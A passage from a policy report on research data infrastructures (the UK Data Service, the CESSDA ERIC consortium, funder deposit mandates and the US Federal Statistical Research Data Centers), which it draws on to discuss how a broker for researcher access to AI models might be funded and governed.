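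The service's advisory committee has much less power than ICPSR's council. It dates from 2019, when the ESRC was revising its oversight of the service after UKRI's creation the year before. The committee meets twice a year and is formally responsible for ensuring that the service is developed and managed as a long-term scientific resource, but in practice its members act as "critical friends" who advise on strategy. Their published remit gives them no vote on the budget and no part in choosing the director. Users do not elect them, and anyone who wants to join has to ask the service's communications team. If the ESRC decided to cut the service by half, the committee could object but could not stop the cut.

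The University of Essex offers some protection because it employs the Archive's staff and signs agreements with data owners. Early depositors even exchanged a pound with the university to seal the agreement. The Archive also has its own contract with the Office for National Statistics, and since 2005 it has been an official place of deposit for public records. The ESRC can stop funding the service much more easily than it can move the collection, because a new operator would probably have to take over or renegotiate thousands of licences.

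A government that funded a model broker in this way would have similar power over it. The risk to the broker's neutrality would be greater, because governments also regulate AI companies and buy their products. The broker might hesitate to approve a study that could embarrass the department responsible for its next award, and an advisory committee like the British one could not protect it.

### Fixing the data pipeline

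In 2021 the ESRC began Future Data Services, a review of what it should fund after 2024. It consulted researchers, data owners, technologists and data service staff. The ESRC's *Future Data Services Phase 1* (2025), subtitled "Fixing the Data Pipeline" and published that November, blamed "broken and outdated processes" for holding researchers back. It called for a federated system, in which separate services would cooperate on data search, access and user support.

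The problem has grown since 2012. Several new services have opened, so sensitive data is now held in more trusted research environments, and a project that needs data from two of them may have to satisfy two sets of rules. Staff who run these environments discussed the resulting delays at a national meeting in September 2024. The description of the meeting in UKRI's record of the award includes complaints about how long it takes to set up a secure project, get the right data approved and sign the legal agreements. Researchers usually have fixed-term grants too, so they lose research time while they wait.

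The ESRC is partly responsible for this fragmentation because it funded new services alongside the old one. Each award gives its holder a reason to build its own website, application form and training course, and nobody has to make them work together. A funder of AI research could make the same mistake by paying for several small access schemes that each contract separately with the same developers.

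Before the report appeared, the ESRC spent £3 million on nine 12-month pilot projects. One, Connect 4, tried to align the policies of trusted research environments so that researchers could combine data from different parts of the UK. Another used language models to extract and classify survey documentation, because doing this by hand had become unsustainable. Others developed training for staff, who are in short supply.

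According to UKRI's web page on the programme, the second phase will run until 2031 and include two funding opportunities. The first supports projects to improve how researchers find and access data. The second, planned for late 2026 to early 2027, concerns the workforce. The ESRC also intends to carry out some recommendations through the services it already funds, without extra money.

The timing weakens the link between the review and the funding. The ESRC committed £37.5 million to the UK Data Service two years before it published the review's findings. Officials had presumably seen early evidence by then, but researchers could not use the report to debate what the new award should require. This could happen again, because the current award ends in 2030, a year before the second phase does.

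### Does the threat of losing the award help?

The case for making a service compete again for its funding is that an institution with guaranteed money can ignore its users. If it might lose the award, it has to keep its costs down and show that people value its work. The 1966 contest supports this, since Essex won partly by offering staff, space and computing that the SSRC would otherwise have had to buy.

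There is less evidence that competition has disciplined the service since then. A rival would need trained staff, secure systems and the cooperation of data owners. In 2007 the Archive moved into a new £6.5 million social science centre, which made Essex even harder for another university to match. No other university has ever taken over the lead, so Essex has probably had little reason to fear being replaced.

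Reviews and reorganisations seem to have done more. Staff put "considered thought" into preparing for a mid-term review in 2010, according to the Economic and Social Data Service's *Annual Report August 2009*. The director's submission had to show how the service had helped research and, through it, public policy. In July 2016, about a year before the 2012 award was due to end, the ESRC advertised on the government's tender site for an outside review of its main data investments, including who used them and what their research achieved (Contracts Finder, 2016). The ESRC also used the start of new terms in 2003 and 2012 to bring separate services together. Researchers were still complaining about slow access in the 2020s, after several rounds of funding. Fixed terms gave the ESRC regular opportunities to address this, but it did not always take them.

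The case against recompetition is that it unsettles staff and makes a service afraid to criticise its funder. The University of Essex has a lot to lose. Its *Research Grants and Contracts Awarded 2011-12* records £15.3 million for the UK Data Service, 60% of all the research money the university won that year and twelve times its next largest grant. This exaggerates the university's dependence, because it counts five years of funding at once. If the award were spread evenly over those five years, it would still have made up nearly a quarter of the research money won in a year like that one.

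The effect on staff is harder to establish. Some people stayed through many rounds of funding. Eric Roughley worked at the Archive for about 25 years from the day it opened, and Matthew Woollard, who led the UK Data Service from 2012, was already running projects there in 2003–04. But an anniversary history is likely to feature long-serving staff, and a director's career reveals little about a junior programmer on a one-year contract. Testing the claim properly would require comparing resignations in the last year of an award with those in other years.

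There is no clear case of the service holding back criticism to please the ESRC, but it works hard to show the ESRC that it is useful. UKRI's record for 2024 includes 68 news stories, several conference stands and leaflets in summer-school welcome packs. Some of this helps researchers find data, and any publicly funded body has to account for its money. But if staff feared the funder, it would mostly affect what they chose not to say, and a list of activities wouldn't show that.

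On this evidence, a funder gains more from reviewing a service regularly than from threatening to replace it. A funder could give a model broker a six-year award, with an independent review after three years. For the review to have any force, the funder would need to publish it before deciding on the next award.

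## A consortium of states: CESSDA ERIC

The UK Data Service depends on one British funder. It is Britain's service provider in CESSDA, a consortium of 22 countries with a small central office in Bergen, Norway. The countries share the cost of that office, and each pays for its own archive. A budget cut in one country can therefore damage the archive there without closing the others.

### What an ERIC is

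Governments that want to run a research facility together need an organisation that can own property, sign contracts and employ people. The Council of the European Union created a legal form for this purpose, the European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC), in *Council Regulation (EC) No 723/2009* (2009), which was amended in 2013. The founders must include at least one EU member state and two other countries that are either EU members or "associated" countries, which are outside the EU but pay into its research programmes. Other countries and intergovernmental organisations can join if the existing members agree, but EU and associated countries must together hold most of the votes.

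Companies and universities cannot become members, although a country may appoint a public body, or a private body with a public-service mission, to represent it. If governments set up a model broker as an ERIC, an AI developer could sign contracts with it but could not vote on its budget.

An ERIC has legal personality from the day its founding decision takes effect. Every EU member state must give it the widest legal capacity that national law allows. Its main work must be non-commercial. It may sell some closely related services, but it must account for them separately and charge market prices where these exist.

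An ERIC can buy some goods and services free of value added tax and excise duty, and set its own purchasing rules. The tax benefit matters most to a consortium that buys expensive equipment. According to the European Commission's *Third Report on the Application of Council Regulation (EC) No 723/2009* (2023), the exemption typically covers only what the ERIC itself orders and pays for in full. A national archive that buys its own servers would therefore usually not get the exemption.

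Members are liable for an ERIC's debts only up to the amount they have contributed, unless they choose a higher limit. If a country paid €50,000 a year for five years and the consortium then failed, owing €3 million, the country would lose its €250,000, but creditors could not claim more from it. The ERIC must insure against the risks of its work, and the EU does not cover its debts.

The European Commission decides whether to set up each ERIC, after consulting independent experts. Members need the Commission's approval to change an ERIC's tasks, its seat, its liability rules or the basic principles of its access policy. For changes to contributions, voting rights and data policy, the ERIC only has to notify the Commission within ten days, and the Commission then has 60 days to object. If an ERIC seriously breaks the law and does not correct the breach, the Commission can repeal the founding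 decision, which forces the ERIC to close.

The rule on access policy would give a model broker some protection, because member governments could not rewrite its principles on their own after a study embarrassed one of them. However, the Commission does not review individual applications, so the broker's staff could still treat a critic unfairly.

### Forty-one years to a European consortium

National archives created CESSDA in 1976 as an informal network for cooperating and sharing expertise. In 2006 the European Strategy Forum on Research Infrastructures (ESFRI), which plans large shared facilities, put CESSDA on its list of priorities. A preparatory project followed and ended in June 2010. It produced CESSDA's *D3.4 Statutes*, a draft of the statutes for an ERIC.

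In June 2013 CESSDA became a Norwegian limited company, owned entirely by Norway's Ministry of Education and Research, and each member signed a memorandum of understanding with the ministry. CESSDA's *History* lists fifteen member countries in this period. The consortium began its ERIC application in April 2015, and the Commission's decision to make it an ERIC took effect on 12 June 2017.

The Commission's procedure therefore accounts for only about two of the eleven years after 2006. The law caused some of the earlier delay. The legal form did not exist until 2009, and until December 2013 EU member states had to hold most of the votes in any ERIC. Norway is an associated country, so it could have hosted CESSDA but would not have had equal standing. According to a later Commission report, the 2013 amendment gave associated countries equivalent voting rights because they might host ERICs.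 Norway probably had good reason to wait for the amendment.

The company let the members start work before they had an ERIC, but it made them dependent on one ministry. CESSDA's *Annual Report 2017* acknowledges that the consortium would not have succeeded without that ministry's support. After the change, the ministry closed the company and handed its responsibilities to the Research Council of Norway. A model broker could also start as a national company and later become an international body, if one government would carry the risk in the meantime.

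### Who decides

Every ERIC has an assembly of members, which adopts the budget and appoints the director or board of directors. In 2025, CESSDA's General Assembly met twice, approved a two-year budget and the work plans of six working groups, and admitted Lithuania. Many delegates come from ministries and research funders. Britain's delegates include Richard Welpton of the ESRC.

The archives have a separate body, the Service Providers' Forum, which advises the director. In its annual report for 2025, CESSDA (2026) lists at least ten countries with a delegate who sits on both bodies, including Germany, Norway and Finland. These delegates know the archives' work, but they may also have a conflict of interest. CESSDA pays national archives, including the UK Data Archive, to carry out some of its projects, so an archive's employee can help approve a work plan that brings the archive money.

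The Regulation does not require unanimity or a two-thirds majority for ordinary decisions, though an ERIC's statutes may set stricter rules. When an EU country hosts an ERIC, most of the EU states in it must also agree to any proposal to amend the statutes. This condition does not apply to CESSDA because its host country is outside the EU.

The statutes also set duties for members, including the standards their archives must meet. CESSDA requires every archive to obtain a specific certificate, and by 2025 more than half had done so. The others remained in the consortium, and many were preparing their applications.

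### A small centre and much larger archives

CESSDA had an income of €2.12 million in 2025 and spent €1.34 million, including €763,000 on payroll. At an average cost of €80,000 to €100,000 a year per post, that payroll would pay for about eight to ten people. The national archives combined are far larger, but they vary greatly in size. For *D8 Monitoring report on the organisation and funding of SPs*, Vipavc Brvar, Žibert and colleagues (2023) surveyed the archives in member countries and collected their 2021 budgets.

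| | CESSDA's central organisation | National archives |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member countries, plus European project grants | Mostly national funders and host institutions |
| Yearly money | €1.34m spent in 2025 | Median budget €280,750; mean €1.63m |
| Staff | About 8 to 10, estimated from payroll | Median 6 full-time posts; range 0.5 to 85 |
| Main work | Coordinating shared catalogues, standards and training | Collecting, preserving and supplying data |

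Going by the mean, the 20 archives that gave a figure had about €33 million in total, roughly 24 times what the centre spent in 2025. That overstates the gap, because some archives reported the budget of their whole institution. The British award alone, at £6.25 million a year, is still more than three times CESSDA's income, so CESSDA could not afford to take over the UK Data Service if the ESRC stopped paying for it.

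The shared services include a catalogue for searching many archives at once, a multilingual thesaurus, a bank of survey questions and guides to data management. The central office relies on the archives' own staff for much of this work. For example, Mari Kleemola of the Finnish archive leads the group on certification, and 40 people from 13 organisations joined a task force on AI. CESSDA reported nearly 600 training sessions for 14,000 people in 2024, which its small central office could hardly have run alone.

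The archives that Vipavc Brvar and colleagues interviewed asked the centre for better software, clearer information about existing services and help in persuading their own governments to fund them. Some complained of too much bureaucracy in CESSDA's internal projects. The researchers nonetheless favour a bottom-up approach because "CESSDA are the member archives".

### What a member pays

An ERIC's statutes oblige its members to contribute to a balanced budget. If CESSDA's 22 members had split its 2025 income equally, each would have paid about €96,000. The true average was lower, because part of the income came from project grants. *CESSDA ERIC Offers International Data Services and Training to Researchers*, from the Finnish archive FSD, names Norway and Germany as the main funders of the central operations, so most members probably pay less than the average.

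Germany also offered to fund special tasks for CESSDA on top of its ordinary contribution, and the German archive would carry them out. The arrangement brings in money that other members might not provide and keeps the work in the country that pays for it. A model broker could attract a large funder in this way, but the funder would then have more influence than its vote gives it.

Even a modest fee is a serious expense for a small country. A payment of €40,000 would equal about a seventh of the median archive's budget. Lithuania's national research council pays for membership, so the fee need not come out of the archive's budget, but a government with little money for research may still have to choose between paying the fee and funding the archive.

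CESSDA made an operating surplus of €699,000 in 2024 and €780,000 in 2025, the latter equal to 37% of its 2025 income. Its accumulated surplus reached €2.36 million, enough to cover 21 months of spending at the 2025 rate. Some of this may reflect the timing of project payments, but two large surpluses in a row suggest that the members could either pay less or ask the office to do more, for example to support archives with only one or two staff.

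The reserve makes the central office fairly secure against the loss of a single funder, but CESSDA gives the archives no such protection. In a survey by Vipavc Brvar and colleagues, archives reported that their funders renewed or reviewed their funding every 3.8 years on average, and smaller archives complained that short project grants made planning impossible. The Slovak and Belgian archives existed only as temporary projects when they responded. A country can therefore belong to CESSDA even if its own archive has no permanent budget.

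### Brexit, Serbia and other changes of membership

Britain remained in CESSDA after it left the EU. The Regulation has no article on countries that leave the EU, but it allows countries outside the EU to belong. The European Commission counted Britain among the associated countries in 2023, when Britain was also hosting the seat of another ERIC. Associated countries have nearly the same standing as EU members. If Britain lost that status, it could still belong, but its vote would no longer count towards the majority that EU and associated countries must hold. EU states would still provide that majority, since they make up 17 of CESSDA's 22 members.

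Serbia lost its membership on 27 November 2025. The General Assembly decided that Serbia had not met its obligations under the statutes and had not kept in regular contact. CESSDA does not give unpaid fees as the reason. Serbia's archive was among the seven smallest in the earlier survey, all with fewer than three full-time posts, so it may have lacked the staff to do what the consortium required. The Assembly called the decision a loss for Serbian researchers and offered to readmit the country once conditions improve.

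At least two other countries have left, and one of them has returned. Lithuania belonged to the consortium when it was a Norwegian company, had left by 2022, and joined the ERIC in June 2025. Denmark's archive had belonged since 1976 (CESSDA, 2020), and Denmark was still a member in the 2022 survey but is not on the 2025 list. The consortium kept working through these changes, and its membership has grown since 2017.

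ERICs typically gain members over time. The European Commission found that those at least five years old had 70% more members and observers than at their founding. The Commission counted 26 ERICs in April 2023, and there were 32 by the end of 2025.

If the members decide to close CESSDA, the Assembly must notify the Commission within ten days, and the consortium ceases to exist only after it has settled its affairs. As part of winding up, it may transfer its activities to another organisation. Closure would put the data at less risk than closing ICPSR or the UK Data Service would, because the national archives hold the data and would not close with the central office.

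### Durable but weak

CESSDA's legal form explains less of its durability than it might seem to. The archives cooperated for 37 years without a shared legal body, and national funders kept most of them open. Countries were already members when CESSDA was a Norwegian company, and becoming an ERIC in 2017 gave their consortium a European legal status. A ministry may be less likely to neglect its archive if it has joined a consortium of states than if its archivists only attend a conference, although Serbia shows that this can still happen.

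ERICs find the form harder to use than the Regulation suggests. The ERIC Forum (2019), which represents them, complained that member states applied the rules unevenly and that ministries still struggled with the concept. The Forum has an interest in asking for more support, and CESSDA's director has chaired it since January 2026. But ESFRI (2026) also recommended closer integration of national centres, more consistent law and more secure funding. The Commission found that most ERICs that are spread across several countries have guaranteed funding only for coordination, and that many pay for researchers' access with temporary grants.

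This would be a serious weakness in a model broker, whose whole purpose is to provide access. Each supervised session on a frontier model would cost money, so governments would have to commit funds for access as well as for a head office.

They would also have to give the central body more authority than CESSDA has. If an archive falls short, CESSDA can advise it, offer training or, as a last resort, expel its country. It cannot replace the archive's managers or pay for the staff it lacks. Data owners can accept this because each deals with a particular national archive and can judge its security. A developer that allowed access through 22 national centres under one agreement would be relying on the least secure of them. It would probably insist that the broker be able to suspend a centre immediately, without waiting for an assembly that meets twice a year.

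## Where the data come from: funder deposit mandates

An archive with secure funding still needs people to give it data. The UK Data Archive opened in 1967 with a five-year grant, but its first catalogue, produced the next year, listed only six datasets. Funders later tackled this problem with deposit mandates, which require researchers to offer the data from a grant to an archive. Researchers often ignore these mandates unless somebody checks, and archives get much of their most popular data in other ways.

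### An almost empty archive

Before the Archive opened, a feasibility study found plenty of British data that seemed ready to deposit, but most of the owners then found reasons to keep them. According to the UK Data Archive's anniversary history, some were still working on their data and others had grown attached to them. There also seemed to be legal obstacles to getting the large government surveys. Staff worked hard to win over polling companies such as Gallup, but the first dataset they released was a study of village life that Hampshire's county council had commissioned. After three years the Archive had only a small, random collection.

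The supply of data improved in the 1970s, when government departments began to give the Archive their surveys. The history dates this to the early 1970s in one place and the late 1970s in another. The first breakthrough was a set of local statistics from the 1971 census, followed by large repeated surveys of households and workers. Ivor Crewe, who directed the Archive from 1974 to 1982, thought the departments acted mainly for their own convenience. Job cuts had left civil servants with more work, and sending data to individual academics was not a priority.

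The collection grew from 450 studies in 1975 to 1,400 in 1979, or about 240 a year. After slowing in the 1980s, growth recovered to just over 200 a year between 1993 and 2007, and the ESRC's mandate was in force for most of that period. The Archive grew at least as fast in the late 1970s, when departments supplied data voluntarily, as it did under the mandate. The comparison is rough, because these totals count a national survey and a handful of interviews as one study each.

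The Archive's early years support the idea that an archive with money but no power over supply will stay empty. But it began to fill before it had any such power, because it took over a chore from the departments. A model broker could similarly offer to vet researchers for AI developers, since those that run their own access programmes have to do this themselves.

### From the grant application to the sanction

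The ESRC has required its grant holders to deposit their data since the mid-1990s. Its policy (ESRC, 2021) requires applicants who expect to produce data to submit a plan for managing and sharing them. Grant holders should then deposit the data with the UK Data Service or another responsible repository within three months of the end of the grant. According to UKRI's *Publishing your research findings*, those who deposit elsewhere must still create a record with the Service to help other researchers find the data.

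Mandates usually allow for delays and exceptions. An embargo delays sharing so that the original team can publish first. According to UCSF Library's *NIH Data Management and Sharing Policy*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, lets researchers wait, but they must share data when they publish the related findings or when the award period ends, whichever comes first. A waiver excuses a researcher from sharing some or all of the data, for example because the participants agreed only to limited use.

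The ESRC can withhold the final grant payment if a researcher misses the deadline, according to the DCC, a British centre that advises on research data. It also refuses new applications from the researcher until they have deposited their data. Withholding the payment gives the university a reason to chase the researcher. The ban on applications matters little to someone who is about to retire or has other funders. The final payment also depends on the data meeting a required standard, so the ESRC needs someone to inspect the deposits.

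The ESRC commissioned a review of its policy, and most of the work took place in late 2023. The reviewers surveyed researchers and data staff, held focus groups and read a sample of data plans (Allanson, Daly and colleagues, 2024, *Doing social science data better*). Many participants supported deposit by default, although people who volunteer for such a study may be keener on sharing than those who don't. Participants also reported having too little money to prepare data, and some thought the policy had little relevance to confidential material. The reviewers recommended keeping the mandate but recognising several levels of sensitivity, so that researchers would consider restricted access before deciding they could share nothing.

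### American rules in 2026

At first, NSF required only a data management plan, which every proposal had to include from January 2011. More than 600 people joined two online sessions that ICPSR ran to explain the rule, according to ICPSR's *2010-2011 Annual Report*. Since 22 January 2026, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2026) has also required researchers to share all data supporting a publication when it appears. They must justify any exception in the plan, which reviewers assess as part of the proposal.

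Under NIH's current policy, in effect since January 2023, applicants submit a plan, NIH staff assess it, and the researcher must follow the approved version. When NIH (2020) consulted on the draft policy, many respondents asked for a stronger commitment to sharing. NIH added an expectation that researchers would share as much as appropriate, but declined to require everyone to share everything because circumstances vary too much between projects. A researcher with an acceptable reason for sharing nothing can therefore comply fully, so even perfect compliance would not make all the data available.

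NIH's policy is broader than NSF's in that it covers data good enough to validate and replicate findings, whether or not the data are published. NSF sets a firm deadline only for data that support publications, although it also expects researchers to share their other data within a reasonable time. Data from an unpublished study with null results could therefore more easily go unshared under NSF's policy.

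For applications due from 25 May 2026, NIH (2026) simplified the data-sharing plans it requires from applicants without changing the underlying policy. Staff had evaluated more than 1,100 plans and found most acceptable, at least after minor revisions, but many were too long. NIH therefore replaced most of the narrative with yes-or-no questions about whether, when and for how long researchers will share their data. Researchers who intend to limit sharing have up to 300 words to give specific ethical, legal or technical reasons.

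NIH's *Implementation Update* (2026) extends the new format to existing awards during the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Researchers no longer need permission to change an approved plan, but they must report changes and progress on sharing in their regular progress reports. This saves work but lets a researcher adopt a weaker plan and tell NIH afterwards. The effect on data sharing will depend largely on whether NIH staff read the reports and object to weaker plans.

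Allanson and colleagues, by contrast, recommended giving British plans more space than the current 500-word box and updating them regularly throughout a project. Some evidence for NIH's approach comes from a university in San Antonio, Texas, where Hamidi, Bikkanuri and colleagues compared plans written with and without a template (*Structured Data Management and Sharing Plan (DMSP) templates outperformed non-structured ones*). But they judged only the plans, and a good plan doesn't guarantee that the data reach an archive.

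In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget published a draft rule that could also affect data sharing. Under the rule, federal grants generally could not pay for publication costs. PLOS (2026), a non-profit publisher that charges publication fees, objected. The rule is blocked until 11 December 2026, according to The Academy's *Academy Update* (2026), a newsletter on medical research policy. If it takes effect and researchers publish less, NSF's deadline will apply to fewer datasets.

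### How often researchers comply

In 2018 Jessica Couture and colleagues reported a direct test of a funder's mandate, in which they tried to recover data from 315 projects funded after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. The funder had required researchers to make their data public, but the team recovered data from only 26% of the projects. In about half of the failures, they lost contact with the researcher. The projects came from a single funder and some were decades old, so a funder with a permanent archive and a deadline should do better today.

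The result is no better than that of Dulitzki and colleagues, who got the data for 27% of their social science papers without relying on any particular mandate. The comparison suggests that a mandate achieves little if nobody enforces it, though the two samples differ too much to show that mandates have no effect.

Journals have had more success. In 2013 Timothy Vines and colleagues compared journals with different archiving policies, using only papers that relied on the same type of genetic analysis. Journals that merely recommended archiving did little better than those with no policy. At journals that required archiving and made authors state in the paper where the data were, the odds of finding the data online were almost 1,000 times higher than at journals with no policy. A rise from 3% of papers to 97%, for example, would multiply the odds by about 1,000.

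The policy may not explain the whole difference, because journals choose their policies and authors choose their journals. But timing probably matters a great deal, since a journal can refuse to publish until the author has deposited the data, whereas a funder has usually paid most of the grant by the time the data are due. The ESRC has similar leverage over researchers who want another grant, because it refuses to consider new applications from those who have not deposited their data.

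NSF has made compliance easier to check by taking the dataset records in project reports from its public repository instead of letting researchers type them in directly. This helps NSF see whether a record exists, but someone still has to open the files to find out whether they are usable.

Even a well-enforced mandate would not supply everything that users want. In one year in the mid-2010s, the 20 most downloaded datasets from longitudinal surveys made up nearly half of all downloads from the UK Data Service. Funders and government departments commission surveys like these to serve many users from the start. Ordinary grants mostly produce smaller datasets, which matter for checking published findings but attract fewer users.

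### Supply by law and by agreement

Government surveys gained legal protection on 1 January 2005, when the UK Data Archive became an official place of deposit for public records. For the first time, the law required certain material to go to the Archive. Departments had already been supplying surveys voluntarily for about 30 years, so the new status mainly protected the Archive in case they decided to stop. The duty does not cover a private company's own data or require a government to continue a survey. British law also does not help when another country's government removes data, as American agencies have done.

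Companies usually supply data by agreement, and AI developers would do the same unless a law compelled them. Zillow, an American property website, used to give academics free access to ZTRAX, a database of property sales, mortgages and tax assessments drawn from county records. In June 2021, Nolte warned other researchers in *ZTRAX ends. Long live ZTRAX-based findings and data products?* that the company was closing the programme. They had less than a month to apply for a final round of two-year projects, and access would end in September 2023.

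ICPSR later persuaded Zillow to resume supplying data. In June 2025 ICPSR staff told its council they were completing a multi-year agreement, and ICPSR released the data in January 2026, more than two years after Zillow had stopped distributing them. Zillow now produces the dataset twice a year, and ICPSR is the only distributor. The data are free to researchers at member institutions, and others can apply. ICPSR handles applications and user support, which probably made the agreement attractive to Zillow, much as the British archive's help had appealed to overworked civil servants.

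The collection has more than 400 million records from over 2,750 counties, but ICPSR lists several exclusions, including Zillow's own estimates of home values, rents, property listings and users' searches. Under the old programme, Zillow had said that its contracts with landlords and property managers prevented it from sharing rents. In effect, the company supplies information mostly from public offices and keeps the data that give it a commercial advantage. An AI developer might likewise offer a broker its older models and withhold the newest.

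Two American academics founded Social Science One in 2018 to arrange research access to Facebook data. Researchers waited so long for the main dataset that the project's funders threatened to withdraw in 2019. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had since supplied left out about half of its American users.

| | Funder's rule | Legal duty | Company's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ESRC deposit policy | British public records | Zillow's property data |
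| Who must supply data | Grant holders | Public bodies | The company that signed |
| Main pressure to comply | Loss of payment or future grants | The law | The contract, while it lasts |
| Main gap | Data that no grant paid for | Private data | Whatever the company keeps back |

### What a depositor still controls

A company that supplies data voluntarily can set detailed conditions on their use. Zillow (2026) forbids research for or with a commercial enterprise, which excludes its commercial rivals, and any attempt to identify individuals by combining its data with other sources. Researchers must belong to a known educational, non-profit, government or policy organisation, explain why they want the data, and obtain ethics approval or an exemption. These conditions do not depend on what researchers find, so on paper a critic of Zillow has the same rights as any other eligible researcher.

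Conditions can also widen access. The UK Data Archive and the Office for National Statistics worked out the special licence in the 2000s so that registered users could get more detailed data on stricter terms. Without it, the office might have withheld the detail.

Grant holders have less choice about depositing data, because their funder requires it, but it is less clear whether they must leave the data there. Under the British deposit licence, any depositor can end the agreement with six months' notice, and according to the DCC, the ESRC sets no minimum period for keeping data. A researcher who withdrew a dataset years after the grant might therefore face no penalty. NIH asks applicants whether shared data will remain available for at least as long as the repository's or journal's policies require, so they have to consider this before they start.

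Withdrawing data need not undo completed research. When Zillow closed its first programme, researchers could keep their findings and any new datasets they had made, provided nobody could reconstruct the original records from them. But anyone without access to the original data could no longer repeat the analysis in full. A model broker would need a similar clause to protect published findings. It should also ask developers to keep each tested version of a model available for a fixed period so that others can check the results.

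## Secure rooms and sworn status: the US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers

The US Census Bureau keeps its most sensitive records on its own servers instead of depositing them with an archive. Approved researchers analyse the records from secure rooms called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. Universities and other institutions host the rooms and pay for much of the system. Researchers who want Census data must also become sworn temporary staff of the bureau and show that their work will help the bureau.

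### Who runs the centres and who pays

The Census Bureau opened its Center for Economic Studies in 1982 to develop databases that follow businesses over time, according to *The Center for Economic Studies 1982-2007* (2009). At first, outside researchers had to travel to the bureau's headquarters near Washington to use them. Penn State's *Expanding Access to Census Data* describes the NSF award for a pilot centre, which opened in the bureau's Boston regional office in January 1994. Gray (2020), an economist who helped lead the pilot, counts six more openings between 1998 and 2004, eight between 2005 and 2014, and fifteen between 2015 and 2020.

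The Census Bureau's web page *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*, revised in February 2026, gives the number of centres as 37. Another bureau page lists 40 open locations and more than 50 partner organisations. The figure of 40 may include branches of existing centres. The first centres offered only Census data, but health, labour and economic agencies joined later, and seven federal partners now supply data directly, according to the bureau's *Partner and Collaborating Agencies*.

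Each agency decides who may use its own data, while the Census Bureau runs the programme and the computers. An executive committee, created in 2017, sets common policy and settles issues between agencies. Under its charter, the host institutions have four representatives and a co-chair, who serves alongside the government's chief statistician, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Statistical System* (2024). The other members come from government, so researchers depend on their universities to represent them.

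A centre is expensive, so institutions often share one. The Chicago centre, which opened in late 2002, cost $1.3 million, or about $2.3 million in 2024 prices. NSF contributed $300,000, and the rest came from three universities, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory, according to The Daily Northwestern's *Profs get peak at census research* (2003). In Kansas City, a group of universities joined the local Federal Reserve Bank and the Kauffman Foundation to bid for NSF money, according to the University of Kansas' *University drives creation of new research data center in Kansas City*.

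Hosts also reimburse the bureau for running costs, namely the centre's administrator, the review of results and some related expenses. They may charge researchers to recover this money. These charges vary between centres, so a researcher who changes university may have to pay more for the same access.

The agencies' own fees differ too. The Census Bureau charges researchers nothing directly for its data, according to its *FSRDC Network Fees* (revised November 2025). The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) charges at least $3,000 per project and may add $1,800 to process an application for sworn status. A first-time user of NCHS data could therefore owe $4,800 before paying anything to the local centre.

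Having many hosts spreads the cost. It also means that if one university closed its room, researchers could ask to move their projects to another centre. But none of the centres could operate normally if the bureau's servers or reviewers stopped working.

### One project from proposal to publication

The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) include a sample timeline for a five-year study of how imported goods move through the American economy. An economist planning such a study would first send a two- or three-page outline to the administrator of a local centre, a Census employee who considers whether the project is feasible and likely to help the bureau. The two would then work through several drafts. Once the centre's executive director agreed to host the project, the economist would submit it through the Standard Application Process, the statistical agencies' shared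 online portal.

The proposal must explain why public data would not be enough, set out the equations, and describe the results the team hopes to publish. Everyone using the centre, including American citizens, must live in the United States and have lived there for at least three of the past five years. A foreign doctoral student new to the country must therefore wait three years.

The bureau then reviews the proposal. Most of its business datasets contain federal tax information, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would probably have to review the import study as well. Applicants can expect a decision in 12 to 24 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025), or later if a body outside the portal must also approve. Slides from Georgetown FSRDC (2019) give an average of four to six months for Census data and eight to ten weeks for NCHS data. These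 averages predate the portal, but they describe past reviews rather than expected times.

After approval, each researcher gives fingerprints, undergoes a background investigation and takes an oath. They must also complete security training every year. This includes training on tax data even if their project uses none, because they might see some in the room.

*The Researcher Handbook* (2026), which the bureau issues to users, describes how the centres work. Researchers log in to the bureau's servers from terminals that have no hard drives, and no confidential Census or tax files are stored on the premises. They may not bring laptops or memory sticks, go online or take handwritten notes away. They may keep a phone with them to play downloaded music but must leave the room to answer a call. Outside the room, they may not discuss unreleased results, even with a sworn colleague on the same project.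 Researchers who want to add their own data must have Census staff upload the files.

Researchers can work remotely if they and their projects qualify. The data already travel over a network, so the room mainly controls who can see the screen and what they can carry in or out. Remote access is more convenient but gives up some of that control. A model broker would face the same choice, since a developer could also run a model on its own servers while researchers worked elsewhere.

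To publish anything, the economist must ask the bureau to release it. The bureau prefers results from statistical models, such as regression coefficients, to large tables. It requires extra review if a project releases more than 5,000 estimates from one sample, or more than one estimate for every 30 people or firms. With a sample of 9,000 firms, the economist could release up to 300 estimates without exceeding the second limit.

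Reviewers of business data also check whether one firm could work out a competitor's figures. Suppose imports in one industry total $100 million, of which the largest firm accounts for $80 million, the second largest for $15 million, and all the others for $5 million. The second firm can subtract its own imports from the total and estimate its rival's at $85 million, only 6.25% too high. Under the "p-percent rule", a total T is unsafe if (T − x₂ − x₁) / x₁ is no more than p/100, where x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions. If p were 10, the bureau would withhold this total. The bureau keeps some of its real thresholds secret, so a researcher may be unable to explain publicly why a result is missing.

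The bureau tells researchers to allow at least six weeks for a typical release and does not speed up the process for conferences. It has a quicker procedure for those who need to report only whether an effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant.

When the project ends, the economist must certify in writing what the bureau gained from it. The bureau withholds the final results until it has the certification. It also requires at least one working paper and one technical report. If a journal later asks for changes, the team may reopen the project twice, for up to a year each time.

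### What sworn status means in law

Section 23(c) of Title 13 of the US Code lets the Census Bureau use outsiders as temporary staff if they swear to observe the confidentiality rules in section 9. Those rules allow only statistical uses of the data, forbid publications that would identify a person or business, and let only sworn staff examine individual records. A researcher with this Special Sworn Status can remain a university employee but has the same lifelong duty of confidentiality as a Census employee.

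Under section 214, wrongful disclosure carries up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both. The Census Bureau warns researchers of fines of up to $250,000, because a general federal law, 18 U.S.C. 3571, allows fines of that size for felonies. The Congressional Research Service says only that the higher maximum may apply, but the bureau's figure is probably right, since an offence that carries five years in prison is a felony. Disclosing tax data carries similar criminal penalties under Title 26, which also provides for civil damages.

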